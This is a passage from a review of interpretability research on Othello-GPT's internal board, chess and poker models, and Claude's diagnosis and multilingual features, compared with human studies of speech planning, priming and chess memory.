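Other researchers have confirmed the main result. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, trained new linear probes and edited the model's internal board with nearly perfect success. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports that in deeper models the linear representation of the board generally becomes clearer with each layer, and that the model seems to begin using it about halfway through its layers.

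### How the model computes the board

Othello-GPT has eight layers, too few to follow a whole game by starting from the opening position and updating the board after each move. Each new board depends on the previous one, because a move flips the discs it traps, so 60 updates in a row would need about 60 layers. The model has to work out the current board from the list of moves in far fewer steps.

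Some of those steps are fairly clear. The first layer's attention heads collect information about which squares players have used and write it to the latest token. A probe that predicts whether a square is empty is correct 76.8% of the time before these heads run and 98.9% of the time right after. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which is what a model would need to code discs as "mine" and "theirs".

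Nanda and colleagues also found that the model represents which discs the latest move has flipped. When they removed this information for one disc, the model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if the disc hadn't flipped. The predictions averaged 0.49 errors with this change, compared with 1.69 without it, but the shift was less complete than when they edited the board directly.

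It is harder to explain how the model decides who owns each disc. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) argues that the model uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. Such a bag of heuristics can give the right answer without any general procedure for flipping discs. The researchers couldn't rule out that the model also has such a procedure, but a bag of heuristics was their best guess.

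One of their examples is a neuron in an early layer that follows this rule:

*If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".*

A4, B4, C4 and D4 form a line that starts at the edge of the board. D4 is one of the four centre squares, which are always full, so the rule doesn't need to check it. Suppose B4 and C4 are white, D4 is black, and Black plays on A4. This traps the two white discs, which turn black. It is now White's turn, so A4, B4 and C4 all belong to the opponent, and the rule is correct.

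The rule checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not by which color. If C4 had already been black, Black's move would have flipped only B4, and D4 could still have been white, in which case the rule would be wrong about D4. Other neurons then have to outweigh the mistake for the model to get the board right. This fits another observation by Lin and colleagues, that the model's representation of the board often strengthens and weakens from layer to layer.

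A person who knew the rules of Othello would use the same method along every line, checking who owns the discs and flipping only the trapped ones. A neuron in Othello-GPT that handles a single line next to A4 works very differently. The model therefore seems to represent much the same board as a person would but to compute it by an unfamiliar method.

One commenter on Lin and colleagues' post suggests that Othello-GPT's method may still be close to the best its transformer architecture allows. A general rule would save little if the model had to store a separate copy of it for every line on the board.

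### How much the rules explain

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules throughout the model. For each neuron, they trained a *decision tree*, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the neuron would be. The questions could cover the owner of any square, the latest move, and which discs had just flipped. No path through a tree had more than four questions.

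In layer 5, counting from 0, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. The other neurons may combine more conditions than a small tree can express, or work together in groups. Layers 5 and 6 mostly use the board position to find legal moves, and the earlier layers, which compute that position, had fewer neurons that fit simple rules. So the 45% figure is better evidence about how the model chooses legal moves than about how it works out who owns each disc.

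The researchers then replaced the rule-based neurons in whole layers with the predictions of their trees, and the model still chose legal moves with high accuracy. When they instead removed these neurons or fixed them at their average activity, accuracy fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The model therefore relies on these neurons to choose legal moves, and the trees capture much of what they do.

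In a more specific test, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns of discs that can each make the same square legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the neurons that, according to their trees, respond to one of the patterns. If the trees are right, the model should become much less likely to choose the move when that pattern makes it legal, and the effect should be smaller when the other pattern does.

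The results below are for the 48 squares outside the middle four-by-four block.

| Result of switching off the neurons | Their own pattern | The other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of positions | 7.9% |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of positions | 0.76% |

Large falls were much more common for the neurons' own pattern, so the rules at least partly describe what the neurons do. But in about two-thirds of positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so the model must have other ways of identifying these moves as legal. Singh and colleagues point to work by Jim Maar, who found circuits in Othello-GPT that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't follow local rules.

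The overall rate of legal moves fell only from 99.995% to 99.8% in this test, but this measure isn't very sensitive. When there are ten legal moves, the model gives each a probability of about 10% and illegal moves almost nothing, so a legal move can lose most of its probability and still rank above every illegal one.

The model doesn't always need the whole board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where a probe could read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer where the model's leading predictions were all legal. After about move 30, the predictions often became legal in an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read the full board. This also happened when the researchers required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

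This is similar to the layer-order inversion that Liu and colleagues found in multi-hop questions. Here, it probably happens because most of the empty squares left near the end of a game are legal moves, so a simpler method can often find them. The board still has an effect, since editing it late in the game reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The model seems to use both a shortcut and the board, much as Haiku used both a direct link from Dallas to Austin and a path through Texas.

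### Shared codes for squares and colours

Linear probes treat the board as 192 separate facts, one for each of three possible states on each of 64 squares. A person sees that C5 and D5 are neighbours, and that "mine" means the same thing on both. Separate probes can't show whether the model's internal representation has any of this structure.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, designed a probe to look for it. They gave each square $s$ one vector, $r_s$, and each of the three states one vector, $f$, which all the squares share. A *tensor product* combines the vector for a square with the vector for its state $y(s)$, and adding up these products gives a matrix for the whole board:

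$$B = \sum_{s} r_s f_{y(s)}^{\top}$$

The probe learns to produce such a matrix from the model's activity. To find out whether square $s$ has state $c$, it computes a score,

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c,$$

and chooses the state with the highest score.

Lee and colleagues' probe reached 99% accuracy with 52 numbers for each square and two for each state. One of the two main directions among the states separated empty squares from full ones, and the other separated "mine" from "theirs". The probe had 42% fewer parameters than the ordinary linear probes. When those linear probes were compressed to the same size by a standard method, their accuracy fell to 85%, so the improvement came from separating squares and states, not just from using fewer numbers.

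The vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors nearest to each square's vector belonged to its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for a probe trained on the same positions with random codes in place of the model's activity. Some of this pattern therefore comes from the games, because neighbouring squares tend to have related contents, but a good part seems to come from the model.

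When the researchers used the new probe to edit the board, the model's moves changed as expected, with almost no errors. But they don't claim that the model stores squares and states separately, because they decided in advance to look for this structure and the ordinary linear directions work just as well for editing. Their result shows that the model's board is more organised than a list of 192 facts, and in that respect closer to how a person would describe it.

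### Whether this is a world model

The model trained on random games clearly represents the board and uses that representation to make its predictions. It also seems to contain only one linear copy of the board. When Singh and colleagues removed the directions that a probe used in layer 5 and trained a new probe on what remained, the new probe was right only 33% of the time, no better than guessing among three states.

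By the definition given earlier, a world model should also update its state. Othello-GPT represents the right board after every move, but it recomputes much of the board from the list of moves instead of changing a stored one. Whether this counts as updating depends on how strictly one defines the word. A model can use a bag of heuristics and still have a world model, because a representation can be accurate and useful however the model computes it.

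In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) similarly hold that a model can track the state of the world without finding a compact principle that explains it, and that more sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside simple heuristics. Othello-GPT fits this description well. It tracks the board, but nobody has found a single mechanism in it that corresponds to the rule for flipping discs.

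Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all of them chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, whereas after two million games their error rates were still between about 8% and 17%. When asked for two moves at a time, the fully trained models made errors in 2.8% to 6.2% of cases.

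Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear transformation that would align one model's internal activity with another's. The similarity after alignment was between 69% and 97%, depending on the models and the data. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes provided.

The alignment shows that the models have something in common, but this may not be the board, since any two models that learn the same shortcuts would also align well. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made illegal moves about 24% to 38% of the time. BART and Mistral reached 97% similarity on random games even though roughly a third of each model's moves were illegal. The study is good evidence that many architectures can learn to play legally, but the case for a board inside the model still depends mostly on probes and edits.

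Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested for a world model using only a model's predictions. Two lists of moves can lead to the same Othello position, and a model that tracks the position should accept the same continuations after both. If the lists lead to different positions, the model should recognise continuations that are legal after one but not the other. A model can do badly on these tests even if nearly all its next moves are legal, because many positions allow the same next move.

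The Othello model trained on random games did almost perfectly. The one trained on championship games did badly, although most of its moves were legal. Nanda remarks in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, an early account of the "mine" and "theirs" finding, that the championship model seems to have a much worse world model. Li and colleagues' probes also read the board less accurately from the championship model than from the random-game model.

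A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested what models carry over to new tasks by fine-tuning them on small amounts of data. The tasks depended on the true state, which in Othello is the board, and the researchers checked whether the models generalised according to that state. Othello models tended to treat two different boards alike if they had the same legal next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to write out the board, it could get squares wrong and still produce a board with the same legal moves as the real one. The model seemed to have kept only as much of the board as it needed for the next move.

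This is hard to reconcile with probes that read nearly every square correctly, including squares that don't affect the next move. The two methods may measure different things. A probe searches for the board anywhere in the model's activity, whereas fine-tuning on a few examples tends to pick up the most prominent information, which in a model trained to predict legal moves is probably the legal moves. The model could therefore represent and use the board without relying on it to learn something new.

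The reply works for the model trained on random games, where editing individual squares has precise effects, but not for the model trained on championship games, which failed the first set of tests on the task it had trained for. A person who understood Othello could also use the same mental board for new tasks, such as counting the discs in one corner, so even the random-game model may have a narrower world model than a person.

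### Chess and poker

A model trained on real games can track the board well. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a transformer to predict the next character in records of chess games between people. Chess is more complicated than Othello, with six kinds of piece that move in different ways, but he could still read the positions of the pieces with linear probes. When he edited the model's internal representation of the board, its moves changed to suit the new position.

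The championship Othello model may therefore have failed because it was trained on too few games, rather than because people had chosen the moves. Karvonen used millions of games, while the championship collection had about 140,000. Yuan and Søgaard's results also suggest that Othello models need very many games to learn the rules reliably.

*Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) notes that Karvonen's model also estimates how skilled the players are. The game records don't state skill, but estimating it helps the model predict moves because strong and weak players play differently. Karvonen derived a steering vector for skill and used it to raise the model's win rate by up to 2.6 times. Experiments on random Othello games couldn't have shown this because nobody chose the moves. Neither result shows that the model looks ahead to future moves, which researchers have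 studied in other chess networks.

Kamel and colleagues extended the approach to poker, where players can't see each other's cards. They trained a model based on GPT-2 on more than two million simulated hands. A probe with a hidden layer identified the type of hand, such as a pair, about 98% of the time, while a linear probe did so about 80% of the time. Another probe's estimates of a player's chance of winning had a correlation of 0.59 with the values from simulations.

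The poker evidence is weaker than the evidence from Othello or chess. The probes worked best in the earliest layers, where the activity is still close to the text of the cards, so a probe with a hidden layer may have computed the hand type itself rather than reading it from the model. The researchers also didn't edit the model's representation of the hand, so it isn't clear that the model uses what the probes found.

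### From games to ordinary text

A model trained to predict the next token in records of game moves can develop a detailed representation of the board, even though the text never describes it. This contradicts the claim that such training can teach a model only which tokens tend to go together. It doesn't show that a general language model develops similar representations of the people, places and events in ordinary text.

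Games are an unusually favourable case for learning to track the situation behind a text. A list of Othello moves contains everything needed to work out the board, the rules never change, and a mistake about one square can make a predicted move illegal. Othello-GPT was also trained only to predict Othello moves. A news story leaves out most of the situation it describes, and a model can often predict the next word well without representing the rest.

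Training on text first didn't help models much with Othello either. When Yuan and Søgaard compared models that had already trained on text with ones that hadn't, the text-trained models often did worse, especially with few games. For example, after training on the full championship set, GPT-2 made illegal moves 13.6% of the time if it had learned language first and 5.6% of the time if it hadn't. Any skill these models had learned for tracking situations in text didn't transfer easily to a board.

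Some more direct evidence comes from language. Li and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas, who fine-tuned two language models on simple artificial stories and instructions. The models' activity contained at least weak information about the situation after each step. This is much less than the nearly complete board in Othello-GPT, and the two models were also small and fine-tuned on a narrow task. As a test closer to ordinary use, Li and colleagues suggest looking for a board in general language models whose training text happened to include game records.

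## How people do the same three tasks

A claim that a model does something the way a person does is also a claim about people. Maar and colleagues, for example, introduce their search for planning in language models by noting that people plan ahead for the words they say. Psychologists have good evidence for this, but they can't replace a thought in someone's head and see how the sentence changes. They have to infer the steps from how long people take, where they pause and what they get wrong.

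### How far ahead speakers plan

According to one view of speech, *incremental production*, people start talking as soon as the first piece of a sentence is ready and plan the rest as they speak. Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, tested this by having students add pairs of two-digit numbers and say the sum. One group said only the number, another said "Forty-seven is the answer", and a third said "The answer is forty-seven". A student in the third group could have said "The answer is" immediately and worked out the sum while talking.

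The students didn't do this. They took about 2.3 seconds to start speaking in all three groups. A harder tens column delayed the start by about 200 milliseconds and a harder ones column by about 270. These delays were the same whether the number came first or last, so the students in the third group seem to have worked out the whole number before they said "The".

In a second experiment, a bar on the screen shrank over two to four seconds, and the computer beeped if the students ran out of time. All of them now answered in the form "The answer is forty-seven". The table compares their times with those of the third group in the first experiment.

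| Average time | No deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Before speaking | 2.28 s | 0.63 s |
| Spent speaking | 1.23 s | 1.77 s |

The students were just as accurate with the deadline, but they now did some of the work while speaking. They took about 30 to 40 milliseconds longer to say "The answer is" when either column was hard. They rarely said "um" or "uh", but 19 of the 21 hesitations came just before the number. A harder ones column, which determines the last word of the sentence, still delayed the start of speech by 26 milliseconds. Ferreira and Swets conclude that speakers can choose, to some extent, how far ahead to plan.

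Deciding what to say, as when working out a sum, is different from finding the words. Antje Meyer separated the two in 1996 by playing distracting words to Dutch speakers as they produced simple sentences. A distractor related in meaning to either noun delayed the start of the sentence, but one related in sound interfered only if it resembled the first noun. The speakers had apparently chosen the second noun before they started but hadn't yet retrieved its sound. In other experiments, cited by Brown-Schmidt and Konopka (2015), people describing several objects sometimes planned only the first one before they spoke.

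Human speakers and language models both represent some later words in advance, and both seem to vary in how far ahead they do this. But they may represent different things about those words. Most of the open models tested on couplets carried a rhyme sound forward, while Meyer's speakers represented a later word's meaning before its sound. Rhyming may change that order for people, because a poet has to think about sound early.

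The limits on planning also differ. A person can wait before speaking to plan a difficult sentence, but a standard transformer runs the same number of layers before every token, so it can't delay its first word to plan more. It has to plan with the computation it does before and during the line. Qwen3, which looks back for its rhyme about halfway through a line, is a little like the students with a deadline, who began before they had finished the work.

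There is less evidence that people plan backwards in ordinary speech, choosing earlier words to suit a later one. Before their second experiment, Ferreira and Swets let four students use any sentence that contained the sum. The students could have added words before the number to gain time, but all four said "The answer is" on all 448 trials.

People sometimes rearrange a sentence to start with a word that comes to mind easily. In a 1986 study by Kathryn Bock, people who saw the word "worship" before a picture of lightning striking a church were more likely to say that the church was being struck by lightning. "Worship" had made them think of "church", so they built the sentence around it. Haiku instead kept "rabbit" for the end of the line and wrote towards it. If people do this too, verse is a better place to look for it than conversation.

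### Composing verse from the end

Poets who improvise in front of an audience describe a method much like Haiku's. *Basic technique*, eke.eus' guide to Basque verse improvisation, reports that when improvisers hear their subject, they first think about the end of the verse. According to euskadi.eus' *Bertsolarismo*, they compose the punch line first and use the rest of the verse to lead up to it.

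In *Beginning from the End*, Sykäri (2017) found similar methods in three other traditions by interviewing and observing improvisers in Crete, Mallorca and Finland. For example, in a Cretan couplet, the first line often sets up an idea and the second makes the point. The second line also contains the closing rhyme, so an improviser has good reason to work it out first, even though the audience hears it last.

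This is backward planning on a larger scale than in the carrot couplet. Haiku received the first line and had to find an ending for the second, whereas a Cretan improviser can choose the ending of the couplet and then compose a first line to prepare for it. The improvisers start from an idea as well as a rhyme. Haiku may do something similar, as its "timid hare" in place of "rabbit" suggests.

People don't always compose this way. Experienced Finnish freestyle rappers told Sykäri that they can switch this kind of anticipation on and off. They need it in a battle to surprise an opponent with a punchline, but at other times they may prefer to let the words come freely. So planning only some of its rhymes wouldn't make Haiku less humanlike.

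The evidence for verse is much thinner than for ordinary speech. It comes from what performers and teachers say about their craft, without the timing or controlled comparisons that Ferreira and Swets used. Many Cretan composers found it hard to explain how they made their lines because the skill had become automatic. The performers and teachers are also specialists, whereas someone writing a couplet for a birthday card may well start at the beginning and hope for a rhyme. In some ways, researchers know more about how Haiku produced "rabbit" than about how any of these poets chose a particular word.

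### From "lion" to "stripes"

People recognise a word faster after seeing a related one, an effect called *priming*. In mediated priming, the two words are related through an unstated third word. "Lion" brings "tiger" to mind, and "tiger" brings "stripes", so seeing "lion" might make "stripes" easier to recognise. Mediated priming is the human effect most like a model's use of Texas to get from Dallas to Austin.

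In 1986, David Balota and Robert Lorch tested whether people read a word aloud sooner after seeing an indirectly related word. People started saying words such as "stripes" about 17 milliseconds sooner after an indirectly related word such as "lion" than after an unrelated one, and about 26 milliseconds sooner after a directly related word such as "tiger".

The effect didn't appear when people had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word. *Depth of spreading activation revisited* (McNamara and Altarriba, 1988) discusses a possible reason. People may try to save time by checking whether the second item is related to the first, since a related item must be a word. "Stripes" doesn't seem related to "lion", so the check pushes them towards answering that it isn't a word, which hides any benefit. When the list contained no directly related pairs, and the check was therefore of little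 use, the effect rose from 2 milliseconds to 21. In 1992, McNamara found an effect of about 10 milliseconds across two unstated words, from "mane" to "stripes" by way of "lion" and "tiger".

The usual explanation is *spreading activation*, in which thinking of one concept partly activates its neighbours, which then activate theirs. Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff objected that "lion" and "stripes" may have a weak direct link because they sometimes occur in the same texts, which is the same problem as the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. They found just as much priming between words such as "deer" and "grain", which had no identifiable word connecting them.

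This objection has fairly good replies. Balota and Lorch had people rate how closely the words in each indirectly related pair were associated, and the ratings didn't predict the size of the priming effect. In 1998, Kay Livesay and Curt Burgess counted how often the words in these pairs occurred together and found no relation to the priming. But later studies suggest that spreading activation can't explain every case, and people may sometimes notice a connection only after seeing the second word.

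The experimenters could not remove "tiger" from a person's mind and check whether the person responded more slowly to "stripes". Lindsey and colleagues did something similar in Haiku when they replaced Texas with California and the model answered Sacramento. The evidence for the unstated intermediate step is therefore more direct in the model than in people.

Priming is also a poor match for answering a question, because it seems to happen automatically and doesn't depend on following any particular relation. "Lion" could speed up "stripes" without the person thinking that tigers have stripes. Someone answering the Dallas question has to make a deliberate two-step inference, following two particular relations in order and rejecting Houston, which is also strongly associated with Texas.

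Haiku's circuit has some of this selectivity, because one branch favours capital cities. This makes the circuit more like deliberate inference than priming, although Haiku does it in one run without writing down the steps. In the recall-and-extract account of longer questions, early recall resembles priming and a later stage is more selective.

The effect of a missing step is hard to compare between people and models. In one experiment with both kinds of pairs, McNamara and Altarriba found 24 milliseconds of priming for direct pairs and 10 for mediated ones. Models also do worse with more hops, but researchers have measured their accuracy, not how quickly the right fact becomes available. A small priming effect doesn't show that a person would get the answer wrong, and people can write notes or think for longer when a question has many steps.

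Experiments with newly learned links are a closer comparison. In 1998, Steven Hayes and Richard Bissett taught people to pair invented words, first A with B and then A with C. People later responded faster to B and C together, although they had never seen the two paired. Balesni and colleagues trained models on invented facts from separate documents, and the models couldn't combine the facts without writing out their reasoning.

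The tasks were very different, which may explain the apparent advantage for people. The participants may have consciously linked B and C while learning the second set of pairs, and recognising a pair faster is much easier than answering a question about it. A fair test would teach people and models the same facts in the same order and ask both the same two-hop questions.

### Remembering a chess position

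Much of what psychologists know about how people hold a board in mind comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each. The players rebuilt the positions from memory on an empty board. One set of positions had 24 to 26 pieces, and some were in the middle of an exchange. The other set came from a book of chess puzzles and had no exchanges in progress.

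| Player | Pieces correct, first set | Percentage correct, first set | Percentage correct, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | about 16 | 62% | 81% |
| Good amateur | about 8 | 34% | 49% |
| Beginner | about 4 | 18% | 33% |

When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master's advantage depended on the arrangement of the pieces, not on a better general memory. It didn't come from remembering particular games either, since the master recognised four of the nine puzzle positions but recalled them only slightly better than the rest (83% compared with 79%).

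The study had only three players, so it could easily have missed a small difference on random boards. A later paper, *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, found that stronger players do recall random positions better, though their advantage is much smaller than with real positions.

Chase and Simon argued that players remember pieces in groups, or *chunks*. If short-term memory has room for only about five items, a master who remembers 20 pieces must be storing them in groups of four or five. To find the boundaries between chunks, they filmed players copying a position that the players could look back at. Players seldom took more than two seconds between pieces placed after the same glance, so when players worked from memory, Chase and Simon treated a pause of two seconds or more as the boundary between two chunks. Pieces in the same chunk were much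 more likely to be related than pieces in different chunks, for example by being adjacent or by one defending the other.

Chunks alone don't explain how much the best players remember. In *Templates in Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players up to five positions in a row for five seconds each. Recall got worse with each added board, but the experts still remembered more pieces than the chunk theory predicted. Gobet and Simon proposed that experts also use *templates*, larger familiar patterns with slots for details that vary. *Expert Memory* compared four theories of chess memory and found that the template theory fitted the evidence best.

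Othello-GPT's board seems to have no comparable limit, since a linear probe could read nearly every square correctly. But the model has access to the whole list of moves at each prediction, whereas the chess players saw the board for five seconds and then relied on memory. The closest thing to a chunk in the Othello studies is that neighbouring squares have similar codes, which is much weaker evidence of chunking than a group of pieces stored together would be.

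The chess master and Othello-GPT also respond differently to strange positions. Chase and Simon's master complained about positions that looked unreasonable, while Othello-GPT handled impossible boards as well as possible ones. Othello-GPT was trained on random games and had no typical human positions to learn from, so a model trained on people's games would be a fairer comparison with a master.

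Expert memory also complicates the contrast between a person's general rules and Othello-GPT's narrow ones. A beginner may well work from general rules, but Chase and Simon thought that years of practice replace much of this slow reasoning with fast recognition. Chess players recall a position less well when researchers mirror it, which suggests that each chunk is a particular pattern in a particular place. A common estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks.

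A store of that many local patterns somewhat resembles a bag of heuristics. But chunks help a player recognise and remember a position, while Othello-GPT's narrow rules help it work out who owns each disc. A master can also fall back on the general rules when a position is unfamiliar. Still, narrow rules tied to particular squares don't by themselves show that a model works differently from a person.

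The chess players in these experiments could see the board, unlike Othello-GPT. Blindfold chess, in which a player hears the moves and must keep the position in mind, is a much closer match. The most useful evidence for this comparison would be a record of which pieces blindfold players misplace and how long ago those pieces moved.

### Comparing people and models item by item

The rhyme, two-hop and Othello studies compared models with the correct answer, an edited board or other models. None of them gave people the same items to check whether people and models made the same mistakes, and this is the main comparison still missing. Two systems that both score 80% can fail on completely different questions, which would suggest that they work differently.

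A fairly simple test for two-hop questions would be to give people and models the same questions, using only those for which each of them knows both facts, and limit how long people have to answer. Small models often give the intermediate fact as the answer. If people in a hurry did this on the same questions, the case for a similar process would be stronger. Researchers could also check whether people are slower when the intermediate fact is a year than when it is a country, since models are much less accurate with years.

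For Othello, people could listen to a list of moves and then report who owns each disc. In Othello-GPT, a narrow rule that ignores who owned the discs, like the one for A4, should fail when one of them already belonged to the player who moved. A person who loses track might instead make more mistakes about discs that have flipped many times. If people and the model got the same squares wrong even after allowing for the number of flips, that would suggest they share some of the procedure.

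The regeneration test that Maar and colleagues used on models would also work on rhyming couplets written by people, including people with a deadline like the one Ferreira and Swets used. If a deadline made their lines lead less clearly to the rhyme, that would suggest that they normally plan the ending before they start. Researchers could then compare their lines with those from Qwen3 or Gemma for the same first lines.

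Matching errors wouldn't settle the question by themselves. Rare words and obscure facts are hard for almost any system that learns from experience, so people and models could fail on the same items even if they work differently. Researchers would need to control for how common each item is and check whether the remaining errors match. Response times are harder to compare, because a standard transformer can't take longer on a hard item. The layer where an answer first becomes readable could serve as a substitute, but researchers would need to test whether later layers correspond to slower human responses.

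## Diagnosis, shared concepts across languages, and a workspace for reportable content

Rhyme planning, two-step recall and board tracking have the most evidence, but Anthropic has studied its own Claude models and described other mechanisms that look humanlike. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to form an unstated diagnosis before it asks about a symptom, and to represent an idea with many of the same features in English, French and Chinese. In newer models, a small set of representations seems to play part of the role that conscious thoughts play in people, because the model can report them and reason with them.

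### Diagnosing a patient

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a short medical case about a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant. She has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly high liver enzymes. The researchers asked Haiku which one other symptom to ask her about. Its most likely answers were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine), both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

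The prompt doesn't mention preeclampsia, and Haiku named it only when it later explained its answer. But features for the condition were already active, including some that respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia". In the attribution graph, features for the patient's details activate the preeclampsia features, with pregnancy contributing most, followed by blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then activate features for other symptoms of the condition, including the two in Haiku's most likely answers. Haiku also activated features for a different diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

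When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its symptoms switched off and Haiku's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disorders. Those disorders were the other candidate diagnosis already active in Haiku, so the change resembles the one in the carrot couplet, where "habit" replaced "rabbit". Random damage would be unlikely to produce such a sensible alternative, so this is good evidence that Haiku uses an unstated diagnosis. A swap like the one from Texas to California in the Dallas circuit would be better evidence. If researchers injected features for a disease that the case doesn't suggest, Haiku's answer should change to a symptom of that disease.

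It is less clear that Haiku chooses its question as a doctor would. A doctor deciding between two diagnoses asks about a symptom that only one of them causes. The graph shows only that the diagnosis activates its own symptoms, which could happen because medical texts mention them together.

Lindsey and colleagues raise this doubt about another case, a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Haiku asked about chest pain, an excellent way to tell heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Its features for heart failure had clear inputs from the man's symptoms, but its features for acute coronary syndrome had only weak ones. The researchers couldn't tell whether Haiku had compared the two conditions or had been influenced by information that acute coronary syndrome is immediately life-threatening.

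Their two remaining cases had clearer graphs. For a student with a fever, confusion and a stiff neck, meningitis features led Haiku to ask about a rash. For a woman with a sudden severe headache, features for bleeding around the brain led it to ask about neck stiffness. Meningitis features were also active in her case, though meningitis wasn't very likely. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku often follows logical steps but also uses many heuristics in parallel, some less medically sound than others. They also describe the preeclampsia case as a textbook one with an obvious leading diagnosis. Real cases are often more ambiguous, and a doctor's method of comparing diagnoses matters most in those.

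### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Someone who speaks English and French doesn't have to learn separately in each language that large is the opposite of small. A language model could learn English, French and Chinese as three separate sets of patterns, and would then have to learn this fact three times. To find out whether Haiku does this, Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in all three languages and compared the attribution graphs.

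The graphs were very similar. In each one, features for smallness and for opposites lead to features for largeness. Other features track the language, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text, and help select the word Haiku writes. The researchers then replaced each part of the circuit in turn.

| Part replaced | New features | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "synonym" in place of "opposite", from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
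| Operand | "hot" in place of "small", from an English prompt | an opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | features for a different language | the opposite of "small" in the new language |

The first two swaps are the most convincing because features from an English prompt also worked in French and Chinese. If Haiku had a separate circuit for each language, the English features for synonyms shouldn't have produced a Chinese synonym. The researchers had to set the synonym features to an unnatural strength, about six times their activity in the original English prompt. But the answer changed at roughly four times the original activity in each language, which also suggests a shared mechanism.

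Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues call multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. Only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, which keep the features that matter most to the answer. Haiku therefore activates many of the same features in each language, but it relies on partly different ones to produce the answer.

A broader test used paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations written by Claude. For each pair of languages, the researchers counted the features active in both versions and divided by the number active in either. Near the beginning and end of the model, most features were specific to one language. In the middle layers, translations shared many more features, compared with a baseline of unrelated paragraphs. Translations also shared more features in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, which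 have different writing systems.

English still has a special role. The features for largeness often promote "large" and "big" directly, but their effect on French and Chinese words depends more on extra features for saying a word in a particular language. The English quotation-mark features work mainly by suppressing features that would hold back the English word. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean that Haiku's concepts are multilingual but English is its default output. Earlier studies they cite disagreed about this, with one finding that models favour English representations and another finding multilingual representations aligned most closely with English.

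The graphs leave out an important step. The features for "opposite" seem to turn small into large by changing where attention heads attend, which the method can't trace. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of counterexample to their approach. Haiku and bilingual people can both connect one idea to words in several languages, but the study didn't compare them, so it doesn't show whether they get from idea to word in the same way.

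### Global workspace theory and the J-space

*Global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars began developing in the 1980s, tries to explain why people are aware of only a small part of what their brains do. In this theory, many specialised processors in the brain, such as those for vision and movement, work in parallel without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them, so that the person can talk about it, hold it in mind or reason with it. The workspace has little room, so contents compete to enter. In a later version of the theory, information that enters the workspace causes *ignition*, a sudden burst of activity that amplifies itself and spreads widely through the brain.

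Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude, mainly in Sonnet 4.5. People can put their conscious thoughts into words, so the researchers searched for representations that Claude could put into words if the occasion arose.

The logit lens can list words close to a model's internal activity, but it works poorly in earlier layers because it assumes that every layer represents information in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues corrected for this with the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. It measures how a small change to the residual stream $h$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the final layer, both at that token and at later tokens $t'$. They averaged this effect over token positions and a thousand prompts:

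$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying the activity at layer $\ell$ by the matrix $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out activity that tends to make the model say a word in many contexts, not just in one prompt.

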